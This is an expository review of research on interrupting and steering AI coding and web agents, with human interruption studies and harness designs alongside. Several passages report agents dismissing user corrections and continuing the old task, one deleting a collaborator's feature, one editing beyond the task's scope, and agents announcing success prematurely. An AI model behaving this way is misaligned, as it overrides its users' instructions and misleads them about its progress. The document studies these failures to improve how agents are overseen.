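Pausing an agent should do little harm to its work if the harness keeps the text the model was working from, but changing the instructions partway through can do a lot of harm. In experiments, models that received a correction in the middle of a task often kept following the old instructions. In one test, the strongest coding agents solved about half as many tasks when they received the requirements gradually as when they received them all at the start. These results reflect several causes at once, and none of the experiments measured the effect of a pause alone.

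### Human and model memory compared

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probabilities for the next token depend only on the text before it. The length of a pause therefore shouldn't matter as long as the text stays the same, and nothing in a model corresponds to the way human goals fade.

Other parts of the human account do have rough counterparts.

| What happens to a person | Closest counterpart in a model | Basis |
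|---|---|---|
| A suspended goal fades with time | None, if the text stays the same | Inferred from how models work |
| A sudden interruption leaves no time to note the next step | A hard stop discards an unfinished thought | Inferred |
| Details drop out of memory | Compaction replaces old text with a summary | Inferred |
| Getting back into the task takes time | The model has to process the conversation again | Inferred |
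| A recent goal competes with the suspended one | The old instructions compete with the new ones | Measured |

A hard stop can waste the model's unfinished reasoning. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that interrupting the agent throws away tokens it has already used and makes it redo its reasoning, whereas a steering message wastes little. This is advice rather than a measurement, and the loss presumably depends on how much of the unfinished text the harness keeps.

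Compaction after a long side conversation may remove a constraint that the developer mentioned only once. Reprocessing the conversation after a long break is a smaller problem. AI companies store the intermediate results of processing a conversation so that each step doesn't repeat the work, but they delete these results after a while. The first step after a long break may therefore be slower and more expensive, but the agent's output shouldn't be any worse.

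Competition between goals has the most evidence behind it. In people, it makes an old task hard to resume after an interruption such as a phone call, but in models, it makes the old task hard to drop after a correction.

### Cutting off a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested what happens when someone breaks into that reasoning. They first let a model solve a problem undisturbed and recorded everything it wrote. Then they cut the reasoning at a fraction X of its full length (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%), inserted an interruption and let the model continue. In slightly simplified notation, the two stages are

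M(q) → r

M(q, r, i) → (r′, a′)

- M is the model and q is the problem.
- r is the reasoning up to the cut.
- i is the text of the interruption.
- r′ is any further reasoning, and a′ is the final answer.

The researchers measured accuracy (the probability that a′ is correct for a given X and i) and length (the total number of tokens in r′ and a′). The problems came from school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming contests. The main models were fairly small, downloadable ones such as Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, because companies that sell access to larger models don't let outsiders edit the reasoning midway. The models had no tools, so the experiment covers a single stretch of thinking rather than a whole agent run.

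In a hard stop, the inserted text ended the model's reasoning and it had to answer. Accuracy was generally lower the earlier the stop came, because the model had less time to think. The experiment better represents a developer who says "stop and give me what you have" than one who stops an agent to redirect it. A redirected agent wouldn't necessarily lose accuracy in this way, since it doesn't have to produce a result on the spot.

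Even then, the models often kept reasoning. On the harder problems they did so inside the answer, and some answers grew to ten times their usual length. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues call this reasoning leakage. One model filled its code comments with pages of deliberation, including "So I'm stuck again." Stopping a model early may therefore save less time and money than the developer expects.

The researchers also tried asking the model to hurry while leaving it free to keep reasoning. Accuracy barely changed on easy problems but fell by up to 30% on hard ones, where some models stopped reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer. The paper calls this "panic" and counts a case whenever the model ends its reasoning after using less than 1% of its remaining context. GPT-OSS-20B did this in about 31% of attempts at competition mathematics when the request came 30% of the way through, but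 in only 5% when it came at 90%.

The larger model was no safer, as GPT-OSS-120B panicked in 53% of cases, compared with 31% for the smaller version. When a model has almost finished, asking it to hurry can also make it write more than it would have needed to finish.

### Corrections in the middle of a thought

To test corrections, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues altered each problem, then interrupted the model with a correction that restored the original. In one programming problem, the model first read that a jury gives each band a score from 0 to y, and was later told that scores start at 1. Late corrections reduced accuracy by up to 60% compared with giving the model the right version from the beginning.

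In many of the failures, the model questioned whether the correction was right and kept solving the old problem, a pattern the researchers call self-doubt. Self-doubt accounted for roughly 80% of the errors when the correction came 30% of the way through. GPT-5 classified the errors, and its labels matched human judgment on 88% of a sample of 50. The pattern was more common in mathematics than in programming, and the GPT-OSS models showed little of it.

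After the correction, the researchers added a short guiding prompt in the model's voice, saying that the update came from the user and that the reasoning had to change. The prompt eliminated the loss in accuracy on the two easier sets of mathematics problems and reduced it on competition mathematics and programming. A paraphrase of the prompt worked about as well. With the prompt, GPT-OSS-20B was as accurate on programming problems after a late correction as after an early one, and its total reasoning never exceeded 110% of the uninterrupted length. Continuing from the partial reasoning usually took fewer tokens than starting again.

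The 60% figure probably overstates the problem for coding agents. It is the worst result across many combinations of model and test. The correction also appeared inside the model's own reasoning, where a model has some reason to distrust it, although the researchers had stated in the system prompt that updates might arrive there. When they delivered the correction as a separate user message, as a harness would, accuracy was better than without guidance and slightly worse than with it.

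In the same study, letting Qwen3-8B finish its current paragraph of reasoning before interrupting it made no noticeable difference on mathematics problems. But a paragraph is much shorter than a subtask, so this result doesn't settle whether to wait for the end of a subtask.

*SteerSearch* (Thakur, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found a related failure in small models that answer questions by searching for documents. The researchers split each question into parts and sent the later parts while the model was still working. For example, while a model was finding out which team Louis Dunbar played for, it would receive a follow-up question about how many countries the team had played in. The models often found the evidence for the new question but still answered the old one.

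A model with 3 billion parameters, trained only on questions that never changed, answered 43% of one set of questions correctly when each came in one piece and 19% when each came in parts. Training with interruptions raised its average accuracy on questions in parts from 11% to 31%, and that of a newer model with 4 billion parameters from 37% to 45%, without hurting performance on ordinary questions. At least some of the loss in accuracy from a correction therefore comes from how companies train their models, and they could reduce it.

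### Interruptions that supply missing information

Web agents are closer to coding agents because their actions change something outside the conversation. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) built InterruptBench, a test made from 165 tasks on copies of five kinds of website, including a shop, a map and a code-hosting service. For each task, they had Claude Opus 4.5 write a flawed version of the request and a later message that added a missing detail, revised a wrong one or retracted an unnecessary one. They checked by hand that the agent needed the message to succeed.

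The researchers first ran the agent on the flawed request to see how many actions it took. They then replayed the run up to 60% of that length, inserted the message and let the agent continue. Their main measure, SR(k), is the share of tasks the agent completes within k actions of the message. Most successes came quickly. When the message added a missing detail, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 50% of the tasks within 10 actions and 55% within 30.

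The table compares agents that never received the missing detail with agents that received it in one message. It also includes runs in which the user fixed three flaws in the request with three messages of mixed types.

| Model | Success without the message | Success with one message | Extra output tokens with one message | Success with three messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 55% | 8% | 42% |
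| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 44% | 22% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 38% | 44% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% | 30% | 20% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 8% | 27% | 13% | 24% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% | 22% | 3% | 14% |

Success rises after an interruption because the message contains information the agent needs. An agent looking for the wrong product will fail even if it is never interrupted, so the rise doesn't show that interruptions are harmless. Measuring the harm would require comparing the interrupted agent with one that had the complete request from the start, which the experiment did not do.

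Agents that received three messages should have ended up with the same complete request as agents that received one, but Opus, DeepSeek and Mistral succeeded noticeably less often with three. DeepSeek's success rate did not improve between the second message and the third. Sonnet and Haiku did about equally well either way. Some models may be worse at combining several changes than at absorbing one, but the flawed requests differed between the two sets of runs, so other explanations are possible.

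Interruptions rarely turned a success into a failure. When the message added a detail, 1 to 5 of the 165 tasks, depending on the model, succeeded without the message but failed with it. For retractions, the range was 5 to 10. Agents' behavior varies between runs, so chance could explain some of these cases. The messages also saved work in many runs. All six models took fewer actions on average after a retraction, and Opus took about four fewer after a revision.

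In one failed run, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user told it to start from a place called Randyland. The old starting point remained in the form on the map site, so the agent reported times for the wrong route. A purely verbal test would miss this failure. Coding agents can make the same kind of mistake if they accept a correction but leave behind files or running programs that reflect the old plan.

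Zou and colleagues also tried sending the message at other points in the run. Opus did best when the message came late (57% success at the 80% point, compared with 47% at the 20% point), while Sonnet did slightly better when it came early. The researchers conclude that stronger models make better use of earlier progress and that weaker ones are hindered by it. The evidence for the weaker models is questionable because the table lists the same results for Haiku as for DeepSeek on every website at three of the four positions, which is almost certainly a copying error. The table also gives Haiku 28% at the 60% point, while the paper's other results imply 38%.

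### Coding agents that learn the requirements gradually

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison that InterruptBench lacks. On 75 difficult programming tasks, it compares agents given full instructions at the start with agents given a vague request and then further requirements. A language model played the user, imitating a terse, demanding senior developer. It inspected the agent's code and revealed the requirements over several messages.

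Claude Opus 4.8 solved 51% of the tasks with full instructions and 27% when the requirements came gradually. GPT-5.5 fell from 48% to 25%, while its average attempt grew from 109 steps costing $2.78 to 425 steps costing $9.84. Weaker models dropped less because they solved fewer tasks even with full instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, went from 21% to 19%.

In these sessions, the simulated user spoke only when the agent sent a message, usually to present a plan or a finished revision. The losses therefore can't have come from stopping the agent in the middle of an action.

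Of the causes that the researchers' automated review assigned to failed attempts, about a third were forgotten requirements and another third were technical bugs. The forgotten requirements were usually still in the conversation, unless compaction had removed them, but the agent hadn't acted on them. Another 12% or so of the causes were requirements that the simulated user had never mentioned, so the test itself caused part of the drop.

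The number of messages doesn't explain the drop either. With a more forthcoming simulated user, Opus 4.8 solved 29% of the tasks after an average of 3.6 exchanges. With the demanding user, it solved 23% after 6.9 exchanges when Claude Opus 4.7 simulated the user, and 31% after 11.8 exchanges when GPT-5.5 did. Raghavendra and colleagues think GPT-5.5 gave better criticism and passed on the requirements more completely. With only 75 tasks, these differences could also be due to chance. But all three results are far below 51%, which suggests that starting from an incomplete description does more harm than each additional message.

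*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026) reconstructed 109 tasks from real coding sessions and counted how often a simulated user had to correct each agent. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 63% of the time with about 1.4 corrections per task, while MiniMax-2.7 passed 40% of the time with about 2.2. Across seven models, the correlation between success and corrections was −0.92. As with the logs of real sessions, this correlation doesn't show that corrections make agents fail, because weak agents need more of them. The simulated user also has to wait until the agent finishes its turn, so the test doesn't measure how interrupting an agent affects its work.

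### The same run with and without a change

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct and most recent evidence on coding agents in *SWE-Shift*. They tested 17 systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which are much stronger than the models in the other experiments. They let an agent work on a programming task, saved its files and conversation at one of nine points, and resumed the saved run twice, once with nothing changed and once with something new for the agent to encounter, such as a colleague's edit, a revised goal or a test result that no longer applied.

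Every system did worse after the change. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67% of the unchanged continuations and 25% of the changed ones, while Claude Fable 5.1's success rate fell from 62% to 18%. Both continuations started from the same saved state, so the pause can't explain the gap.

The scoring explains some of it. After a change, the agent had to complete the task, preserve other people's valid work and, in many scenarios, check the current state before editing. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol passed all 39 original tests but had removed a feature that a collaborator had just added. Most developers would call that a failure. In another, the original checks passed, but the agent had not consulted the source of evidence again after its last edit and had changed more code than the task allowed, which some developers might forgive. The changed tasks may also be harder even without an interruption. The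 experiment would need agents that faced the new conditions from the start to separate that difficulty from the effect of a change midway.

Many of the changes were also unlike a steering message. In the most similar kind, a hidden constraint became visible during the work. For each kind of change, Huang and colleagues report a paired score, which mainly counts cases where the agent succeeded in both continuations. On newly visible constraints, 13 of the 17 systems scored zero, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 16%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 15%.

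Another experiment with five of the systems supports the idea that old text competes with new instructions. The researchers told the agent that something had changed, showed it the current files and other relevant state, and removed the conversation from before the change. Together these steps raised the paired score by 6 to 9 percentage points, and removing the old conversation helped most in four of the five systems. Raising the token limit beyond four times its normal level added almost nothing, so lack of effort was not the main problem. Even with all this help, no system's paired score exceeded 18%.

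Timing had a different effect in SWE-Shift than in InterruptBench. GPT-6 Astra's paired score was 20 points lower for late changes than for early ones, and Claude Fable 5.1's was 15 points lower, although a few weaker systems did slightly better with late changes. One possible reason for the difference is that a message in InterruptBench repairs the request, while a change in SWE-Shift can invalidate code the agent has already written. A late change also comes with a longer conversation and less work remaining, and the experiment doesn't separate these factors.

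### Is it the pause or the new instructions?

*The Intervention Penalty* (2026) argues that frequent human checkpoints themselves make coding agents worse, much as micromanagement makes employees worse. The paper hypothesizes a penalty for frequent intervention, expresses it as a formula and simulates the consequences. In the simulation, the frequency of intervention may predict poor results better than the remaining differences in capability do. That result depends on the penalty built into the simulation, so it can't establish that real agents suffer one. The analogy with employees is also weak, since micromanagement can discourage people and take up their working time, while giving an approval doesn't discourage a model or use up its working time.

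Waiting for an approval mainly delays the work, because the approval adds little or nothing to the text the model reads. If the developer approves a command after ten minutes, the agent loses ten minutes and perhaps some stored computation, but it has no new instruction to reconcile with the old ones. A denial, by contrast, rules out part of the agent's plan.

A hard stop falls somewhere in between. It can waste an unfinished thought or leave a command half done, and if the developer demands an immediate answer, that answer will probably be worse. The interruption itself causes these problems, but they should be small if the harness keeps the partial work and the agent continues.

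The larger losses occur when the agent's task changes. They appeared in SWE-INTERACT, where the user never interrupted the agent while it was working, and in SWE-Shift, where the comparison run had the same pause but no change of task. Conflicting edits by users have a similar effect. In *SWE-Touch* (2026), the edit to the code lowered success, not the message that came with it. It is unclear how much of the loss comes from changing course and how much from the new task being harder.

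To measure the effect of the pause alone, researchers would have to stop one copy of a saved run, tell it only to continue, and compare it with an uninterrupted copy. Comparing a corrected agent with one that had the revised instructions from the start would show how much receiving them late set the agent back, minus any benefit from its earlier work.

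## When is a person least disturbed, and can software find those moments?

Interruptions annoy people less when they arrive between two pieces of work than in the middle of one. In some experiments, people also resumed faster or made fewer errors. Software can find some of these moments by tracking what a person does on a computer. One system found 59% of them in programming work, and its users reported 20% less frustration when it held messages until one of these moments.

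### How people divide up an activity

Psychologists study how people divide an activity into parts by showing them a film of someone at work and asking them to mark each point where one meaningful unit ends and the next begins. This research, known as event segmentation, goes back to experiments Newtson published in 1973. Observers working separately mark many of the same points, even in tasks they have never done themselves. They say they look for a change in the object the person is handling, in the action, or in its pace.

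The units nest inside one another. Zacks, Tversky and Iyer asked observers to mark the largest meaningful units in films of household chores, and also the smallest. *Examining the Effect of Interruptions at Different Breakpoints and Frequencies*, a 2019 master's thesis by Powers at Old Dominion University, describes their example of making a bed. Putting on a sheet is a large unit, and it contains small ones such as opening a drawer, taking the sheet out and unfolding it. According to Iqbal and Bailey's *Oasis*, the ends of large units coincided with the ends of small ones more often than chance would predict.

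Observers are far from full agreement on where breakpoints fall, and their judgments depend on what they know as well as on the work itself. Powers cites a study in which graduate students watched a film of a child doing a task. Those who had first learned about the child's pets and tastes divided the film into much larger units. Instructions also affect how finely people divide an activity.

### Why a boundary should be a better moment

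Miyata and Norman suggested in 1986 that finishing a task frees the mental resources a person had devoted to it. An interruption should therefore do less harm at that point, before the person starts the next task.

Theories of memory lead to the same prediction. A developer who has just finished one bug fix and not yet started another has little to remember. A developer who is halfway through renaming a function has to remember the purpose of the change, which files still need it and what to type next, and may forget any of this during an interruption. Salvucci, whose work Powers reviews, adds that people have to reconstruct the situation by looking at the screen again, and that there is more to reconstruct in the middle of a subtask.

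The direct evidence for a dip in mental workload comes from pupils, which widen with mental effort. In a 2005 experiment, people's pupils indicated less effort at the boundaries between subtasks, and least between the largest subtasks. Iqbal and Bailey cite a later analysis as evidence that effort drops briefly at boundaries, but Powers reports that the difference was not statistically significant.

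Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, used such measurements to choose when to interrupt. People resumed sooner and were less annoyed when interruptions came at the boundaries with the lowest predicted workload. However, according to Powers, the timing made no difference to the workload they reported.

### Experiments on timing

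In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey had 25 people mark the breakpoints in recordings of three computer tasks. They then interrupted 16 other people as they corrected a document, summarized a news clip and searched the web for a publication. The interruption filled the screen with a paragraph of news, and the person had to give it a suitable headline. It came at a predicted best moment, a predicted worst moment, a random moment or not at all. In the document task, the predicted best moment was just after the person finished a correction, and the predicted worst was during one.

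Annoyance was 56% higher at the worst moments than at the best ones, and frustration was 49% higher. (The first figure is given in the paper's introduction as a 56% reduction, but going from the worst moments to the best would reduce annoyance by about 36%.) The comparison with random moments matters more in practice, because software that ignores what the user is doing interrupts more or less at random. The results for that comparison were weaker. Average annoyance was 43% higher at random moments than at the best ones, but only the ratings of time pressure differed reliably.

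Timing had no significant effect on how long the tasks took or on resumption lag, though Powers says the study found a shorter lag. The researchers' log recorded events only to the nearest second, so it could have missed a small difference. One of the worst moments also came while the news clip was playing, so the interruption covered the video that people had to summarize, a problem unrelated to mental workload.

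Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, compared interruptions during tasks with interruptions between them. Fifty people did tasks of about 30 seconds each, such as adding four numbers or answering questions about a passage. Half received interruptions midway through a task, and the other half received the same interruptions just after finishing one.

| Measure | Interrupted during tasks | Interrupted between tasks |
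|---|---|---|
| Errors per ten tasks | About 2 | About 1 |
| Annoyance on a scale of 1 to 25 | 11.4 | 7.3 |
| Rise in anxiety on a scale of 20 to 80 | 11.7 points | 6.3 points |

People in the first group took 3% to 27% longer on interrupted tasks than on similar uninterrupted ones, depending on the kind of task. The second group had no such slowdown. But the two groups did not differ reliably in how long they took overall, so the study doesn't establish that better timing saves time.

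People in the first group made about as many errors on uninterrupted tasks as on interrupted ones. Bailey and Konstan attribute this to people expecting to be interrupted. If they are right, a developer who knows that an agent may ask for permission at any moment could work less accurately even when it doesn't ask.

Mental effort also seems to outlast the task. Even people interrupted between tasks found the interruptions more annoying after a hard task than after an easy one, and one participant wanted a break first. A notification that appears as soon as someone finishes a difficult task may still be slightly too early.

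Powers tested longer and more realistic work. Fifty-four students planned a weekend in Chicago by choosing a rental car, scheduling activities and picking a restaurant. Each part took about 11 minutes. Powers divided the work into a hierarchy of subtasks beforehand, then interrupted students at coarse breakpoints, at fine ones or not at all. The interruptions were pop-up messages of about 16 words, such as an offer of cheaper tickets on weekdays.

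| Measure | No interruption | Coarse breakpoint | Fine breakpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resumption lag | None | 3.2 seconds | 8.6 seconds |
| Reported workload (sum of six ratings) | 47.9 | 51.5 | 55.7 |
| Completion time, excluding interruptions | 675 seconds | 661 seconds | 681 seconds |
| Errors | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Students reported reliably higher workload when interrupted at fine breakpoints than when interrupted at coarse breakpoints or not at all, and the latter two conditions did not differ reliably. Frustration was reliably higher at fine breakpoints than without interruptions, but the difference between fine and coarse breakpoints could be due to chance. Errors and completion time did not differ reliably between conditions. Receiving three interruptions rather than one also made no difference to performance, perhaps because students soon learned that the messages required no action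 and spent less time reading them.

Interruptions at coarse breakpoints did little measurable harm in this study, but this doesn't show that fine breakpoints are bad moments in general. A coarse breakpoint came after the student had written down everything about one restaurant and before they opened the page for the next. A fine one came after they had looked at the prices on a menu and before they recorded the average. A student interrupted at that point was holding numbers in their head and may have had to reread the menu afterward. Adamczyk and Bailey would probably have classed this as one of the worst moments to interrupt.

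The three studies agree more about people's feelings than about their performance. Badly timed interruptions made people more annoyed or frustrated, or made the work seem harder. The evidence on resumption lag and errors is mixed, and none of the three found that the timing of interruptions changed the total time people spent on tasks.

### Teaching software to recognize breakpoints

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the tasks in advance and chose the moments themselves. Software for everyday use has to find breakpoints in work that nobody has planned for it. Iqbal and Bailey, in *Understanding and Developing Models for Detecting and Differentiating Breakpoints during Interactive Tasks* (2007), built models to do this in five stages:

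1. Six people each recorded at least an hour of their own work on their own computers. Two were editing documents, two were editing images and two were programming.
2. Twenty-four observers, eight for each kind of work, watched the recordings and marked coarse, medium and fine breakpoints. They made 3,074 marks and explained each one.
3. The researchers divided the recordings into 10-second windows and kept the breakpoints that enough observers had marked in the same window. This left 445.
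4. For each window, they counted events that might indicate a breakpoint, such as completing a search or switching to another file. They did the same for a sample of windows without breakpoints.
5. They trained small neural networks to predict the type of breakpoint from these counts, and tested them on examples left out of the training.

In programming, the observers usually marked a coarse breakpoint when the person switched to something unrelated, such as a music player. Medium breakpoints included moving to another source file or from the code to the debugger, and fine ones included finishing a compile or starting a new method. The observers did not mark the end of each line of code, because they saw no clear break in the quick succession of typing, deleting and scrolling.

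One network separated coarse breakpoints from everything else in all three kinds of work. Three other networks, one for each kind of work, separated medium breakpoints, fine breakpoints and moments without a breakpoint from one another.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy from always choosing the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse breakpoints, all work | 87% | 50% |
| Medium and fine, document editing | 69% | 39% |
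| Medium and fine, image editing | 76% | 50% |
| Medium and fine, programming | 76% | 51% |

In programming, the model identified 36 of the 46 fine breakpoints. It also reported a fine breakpoint in 7 of the 29 windows that had none.

These figures overstate how useful the models would be in continuous use. About half the examples used to test the coarse model were coarse breakpoints, but only 106 of the 2,306 windows in the full recordings contained one. As a rough illustration, if the model's error rates in the test held across the recordings, it would find about 95 of the 106 and raise about 345 false alarms. Some of the false alarms would fall on medium or fine breakpoints, where an interruption might still do less harm than usual.

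The criterion for fine breakpoints was also loose. In five of the six recordings, a window counted if it had just two marks from the eight observers. When the six people later marked breakpoints in their own recordings, the models did worst on the two programmers. The medium and fine model was 50% accurate for one and 14% for the other. Observers had to guess from the screen when a train of thought had ended, which the programmers themselves knew.

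### What happened when software held messages back?

Iqbal and Bailey then built Oasis, a program that delivers notifications at breakpoints. When an application such as an email program has a notification to show, it sends Oasis a request that specifies a type of breakpoint and a maximum wait. Every few seconds, Oasis evaluates the last 30 seconds of activity. It lets the application show the notification when it detects a suitable breakpoint or when the wait runs out.

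An application can also ask for the coarsest breakpoint within a time limit. Oasis then has to decide at each smaller breakpoint whether to wait for a better one. It estimates the chance from past intervals between breakpoints:

P = (past intervals from this type to a coarser one that lasted X seconds or less) / (all past intervals from this type to a coarser one)

X is the number of seconds left. Suppose a user reaches a medium breakpoint with 50 seconds left. If 4 of 20 earlier intervals between a medium breakpoint and the next coarse one lasted 50 seconds or less, the chance of reaching a coarse breakpoint in time is 20%. If the threshold for waiting is 50%, Oasis delivers the message now.

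The researchers trained new models for Oasis on six people's programming and diagram editing. In tests on the same people's data, the programming models found 71% of coarse breakpoints, 84% of medium ones and 96% of fine ones. But with six new people, Oasis and the users agreed on the location of only 43% of breakpoints in programming and 40% in diagram editing. The models were even worse at identifying a breakpoint's type, finding between 2% and 42% of each type.

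The researchers responded by training models to detect breakpoints without identifying their type. These found 59% of breakpoints in programming and 52% in diagram editing. An earlier report on the same work, *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2007), also concludes that the models detect breakpoints reasonably well but distinguish the types less well than expected.

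The simpler models were good enough to help. Sixteen students spent about two hours either programming image filters or designing a leisure space, and each received 16 notifications. Oasis delivered some at once and held others until the next breakpoint it detected. Waiting reduced reported frustration by 20% and reaction time by 25%, with an average delay of about 90 seconds.

Reaction time here means how long people took to acknowledge a notification. A shorter reaction time suggests that the notification came when they were ready for it, but doesn't show that their work suffered less. The researchers also measured how long people took to resume work, but their summary of the results reports no improvement.

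### Would this work for messages from a coding agent?

Most of the messages in the laboratory experiments, such as news headlines and invented stock tips, were unrelated to the person's work and could be ignored without loss. But an agent's question may be about the file the developer has open. Participants in the Oasis study wanted messages relevant to their task at a fine or medium breakpoint, while they still had the task in mind, and preferred to get general news at a coarse one. By that reasoning, a developer would want to hear sooner from an agent working on the same code than from one working on a separate project.

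To apply this preference, software has to tell fine breakpoints from coarse ones, which Oasis did badly. In the study, the users labelled the types afterward. A simpler rule would be to deliver relevant messages at the next breakpoint of any type and hold the rest until the developer switches to an unrelated program, which is easier to detect.

The evidence for less frustration also depends heavily on self-report. Adamczyk and Bailey's participants filled in a questionnaire after each of 12 trials, including a question about how respectful the interrupting program had been of their task. Answering it repeatedly may have made them notice the timing more than they normally would. Lower frustration is a benefit in itself for someone who receives dozens of requests a day, but it doesn't show that they will write better code or make better decisions about the requests.

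Detecting breakpoints may also be harder when an agent does much of the typing. The models depend on events such as finishing a search or switching files. A developer reading an agent's changes or thinking about a design produces few such events, so the software could mistake concentration for idleness. If the agent is editing in the same program, the software could confuse its activity with the developer's.

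Waiting has a cost as well. In the 2007 programming recordings, the next medium breakpoint came on average about two and a half minutes after a fine one, and the next coarse one almost seven minutes after. The intervals varied widely, so some waits would be much longer. An agent that has stopped to ask for permission does nothing in the meantime. With Oasis's average delay of 90 seconds, 20 requests would add half an hour of waiting. (Delaying a message in the other direction, from the developer to the agent, has a different cost, since the agent may continue with the wrong work.)

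A maximum wait limits how long a message can be delayed. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani tested this approach, which they call bounded deferral, in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*. If the person reaches a natural pause before the limit, the only harm is the delay. If they are still busy when the limit expires, the message arrives late and interrupts them anyway. The limit should therefore depend on how much harm a delay would do. A request to approve a command that is holding up the whole job might justify a limit of a few seconds, while a report that the agent has finished could wait until lunch.

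## Where are the breakpoints in an agent's work?

A harness can detect the end of each action exactly, and several current tools deliver steering messages at that point. But an action often ends partway through a larger change to the code. More natural places to pause, such as after a passing test run, are harder for software to recognize.

### An example run

Suppose a developer types "People with a plus sign in their email address can't log in. Fix it, add a test and commit." The agent plans to find the cause, fix it, add a test and commit.

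| Step | Action | Result | Larger boundary reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests | All pass, because none covers this bug | None |
| 2 | Search for the login code | Finds login.py and email.py | None |
| 3 | Read login.py | It calls a function in email.py | None |
| 4 | Read email.py | The function removes plus signs | End of a plan stage (finding the cause) |
| 5 | Edit email.py so that callers must specify whether to keep plus signs | File changed | None |
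| 6 | Edit login.py to match | File changed | None |
| 7 | Run the tests | One fails, because signup.py also calls the function | End of an edit-and-test cycle |
| 8 | Edit signup.py to match | File changed | None |
| 9 | Run the tests | All pass | End of a cycle and of a plan stage (the repair) |
| 10 | Write a test for plus signs | File changed | None |
| 11 | Run the tests | All pass | End of a cycle and of a plan stage (the new test) |
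| 12 | Commit | Git records the changes | Commit |

Every step also contains smaller boundaries, which fall between consecutive tokens the model writes, between the proposed action and its execution, and after the result returns.

### What is unfinished at each boundary?

| Boundary | What is unfinished | What an interruption leaves behind | Can the harness detect it without guessing? |
|---|---|---|---|
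| Between tokens | A sentence, a thought or a request | Partial text to keep or discard | Yes |
| Between a proposed action and its execution | The action | A request with no result, and unchanged files | Yes |
| After a result returns | The model's response to the result, and often a change that spans several files | A complete record, but possibly broken code | Yes |
| After an edit-and-test cycle | Later changes, and the repair if a test failed | Code that someone has just tested | Only if it can recognize a test command |
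| Between stages of a plan | The later stages | One finished part of the plan | Only if the agent reports its progress accurately |
| At a commit | Anything planned for later commits | A saved version in the project's history | Yes, by comparing the history before and after each action |

The Codex harness already reports many of these boundaries to other programs. According to OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, it sends an event when a command or file change starts or finishes, and when an action needs approval. The event for a finished command can include its exit code, a number that normally indicates success or failure, but the receiving program has to work out from the command's text whether it was a test. Codex also sends an event when the agent updates its plan, with each stage marked as pending, in progress or completed. The model supplies those labels, and agents often announce success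 too early.

A boundary that is convenient for the software can fall in the middle of a change. After step 5, the harness has a complete record of a successful edit, but login.py still calls the function the old way, so nobody can log in. A developer who stopped the agent there and took over would be left with a worse bug than the original.

It can also fall inside a unit of reasoning. After step 3, the model's context contains the call to the function but not the function itself, which isn't enough to locate the fault. If a message arrives then, the model may respond with only part of the evidence. Codex marks the boundaries between sections of its reasoning summaries, but a section may not contain a finished line of thought.

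### When does a steering message reach the model?

In Claude Code, a steering message reaches the model as soon as the running actions finish, according to Anthropic. GitHub describes the same rule for its Copilot agent, and adds that a message waits for the next turn if the current turn ends first.

OpenClaw, a program for running agents, also waits for actions to finish before delivering a message. According to its documentation, this keeps each result paired with the request that produced it. But the end of an action can still be a bad time to interrupt the task. In the example, a message sent during step 5 would arrive just after that step, while the login code is broken.

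Some actions take much longer than an edit. If the tests in step 7 took half an hour, a message in Claude Code wouldn't normally have to wait that long. According to Anthropic, a shell command can run for up to two minutes by default, and the model can request up to ten. When a command exceeds its limit, the harness usually moves it to the background, where it keeps running, and gives the model a result that explains this. The model can receive the message at that point too.

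A developer who doesn't want to wait can press Ctrl+Enter to move the command to the background immediately. If the model is only writing text, or the action can't move to the background, the same keys interrupt the turn. If a test run moves to the background, the agent may start editing files in response to the message while the tests are still running, so the results could reflect a mixture of old and new code.

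In Codex, pressing Enter adds the message to the current turn and pressing Tab saves it for the next one, according to OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*. That guide doesn't specify whether a message waits for a running command. OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering*, written for programmers who build applications on GPT-6 models, is more precise:

- OpenAI's server first finishes the piece of output the model is writing and any tool that the server itself is running.
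- If the model has requested an action from the application, the message waits until the application returns the result.
- Steering never cancels an action that has already started.

If Codex follows the same rules, a message sent during a half-hour test run would wait until Codex returned some result to the model. The server replies "accepted" as soon as it has queued a message, whether or not the model has acted on it. Queued messages may be lost if the connection drops, so an application that displays "delivered" at this point could mislead the developer.

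### Stepping in before the first edit

In *PAUSE*, Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026) interrupt the agent between proposing an action and executing it. Their software does this once per run, when the agent first asks to edit the project's source code. They chose this moment after examining 500 runs by the model Qwen3-coder on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects. The first source edit came after a median of 60% of the run's actions. Until then, the agents had mostly read files, run commands and tried to reproduce the bug.

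The rule for finding the moment is

q(a) = [a is an editor request] and [π(a) ∈ Π]

k* = min{t : q(aₜ)}

- a is a proposed action, and aₜ is the action at position t in the run.
- π(a) is the file that the action would change.
- Π is the set of the project's source files, fixed before the run.
- k* is the position of the first source edit (step 5 in the example).

The harness blocks this edit and sends the task and the conversation so far to a second model, the planner. The planner has no tools and doesn't see the blocked edit or the reasoning attached to it. It writes one plan that identifies the likely cause, the code to change and the repair. The harness adds the plan to the conversation as a user message, and the agent continues. The agent may propose the same edit again, and PAUSE doesn't step in a second time.

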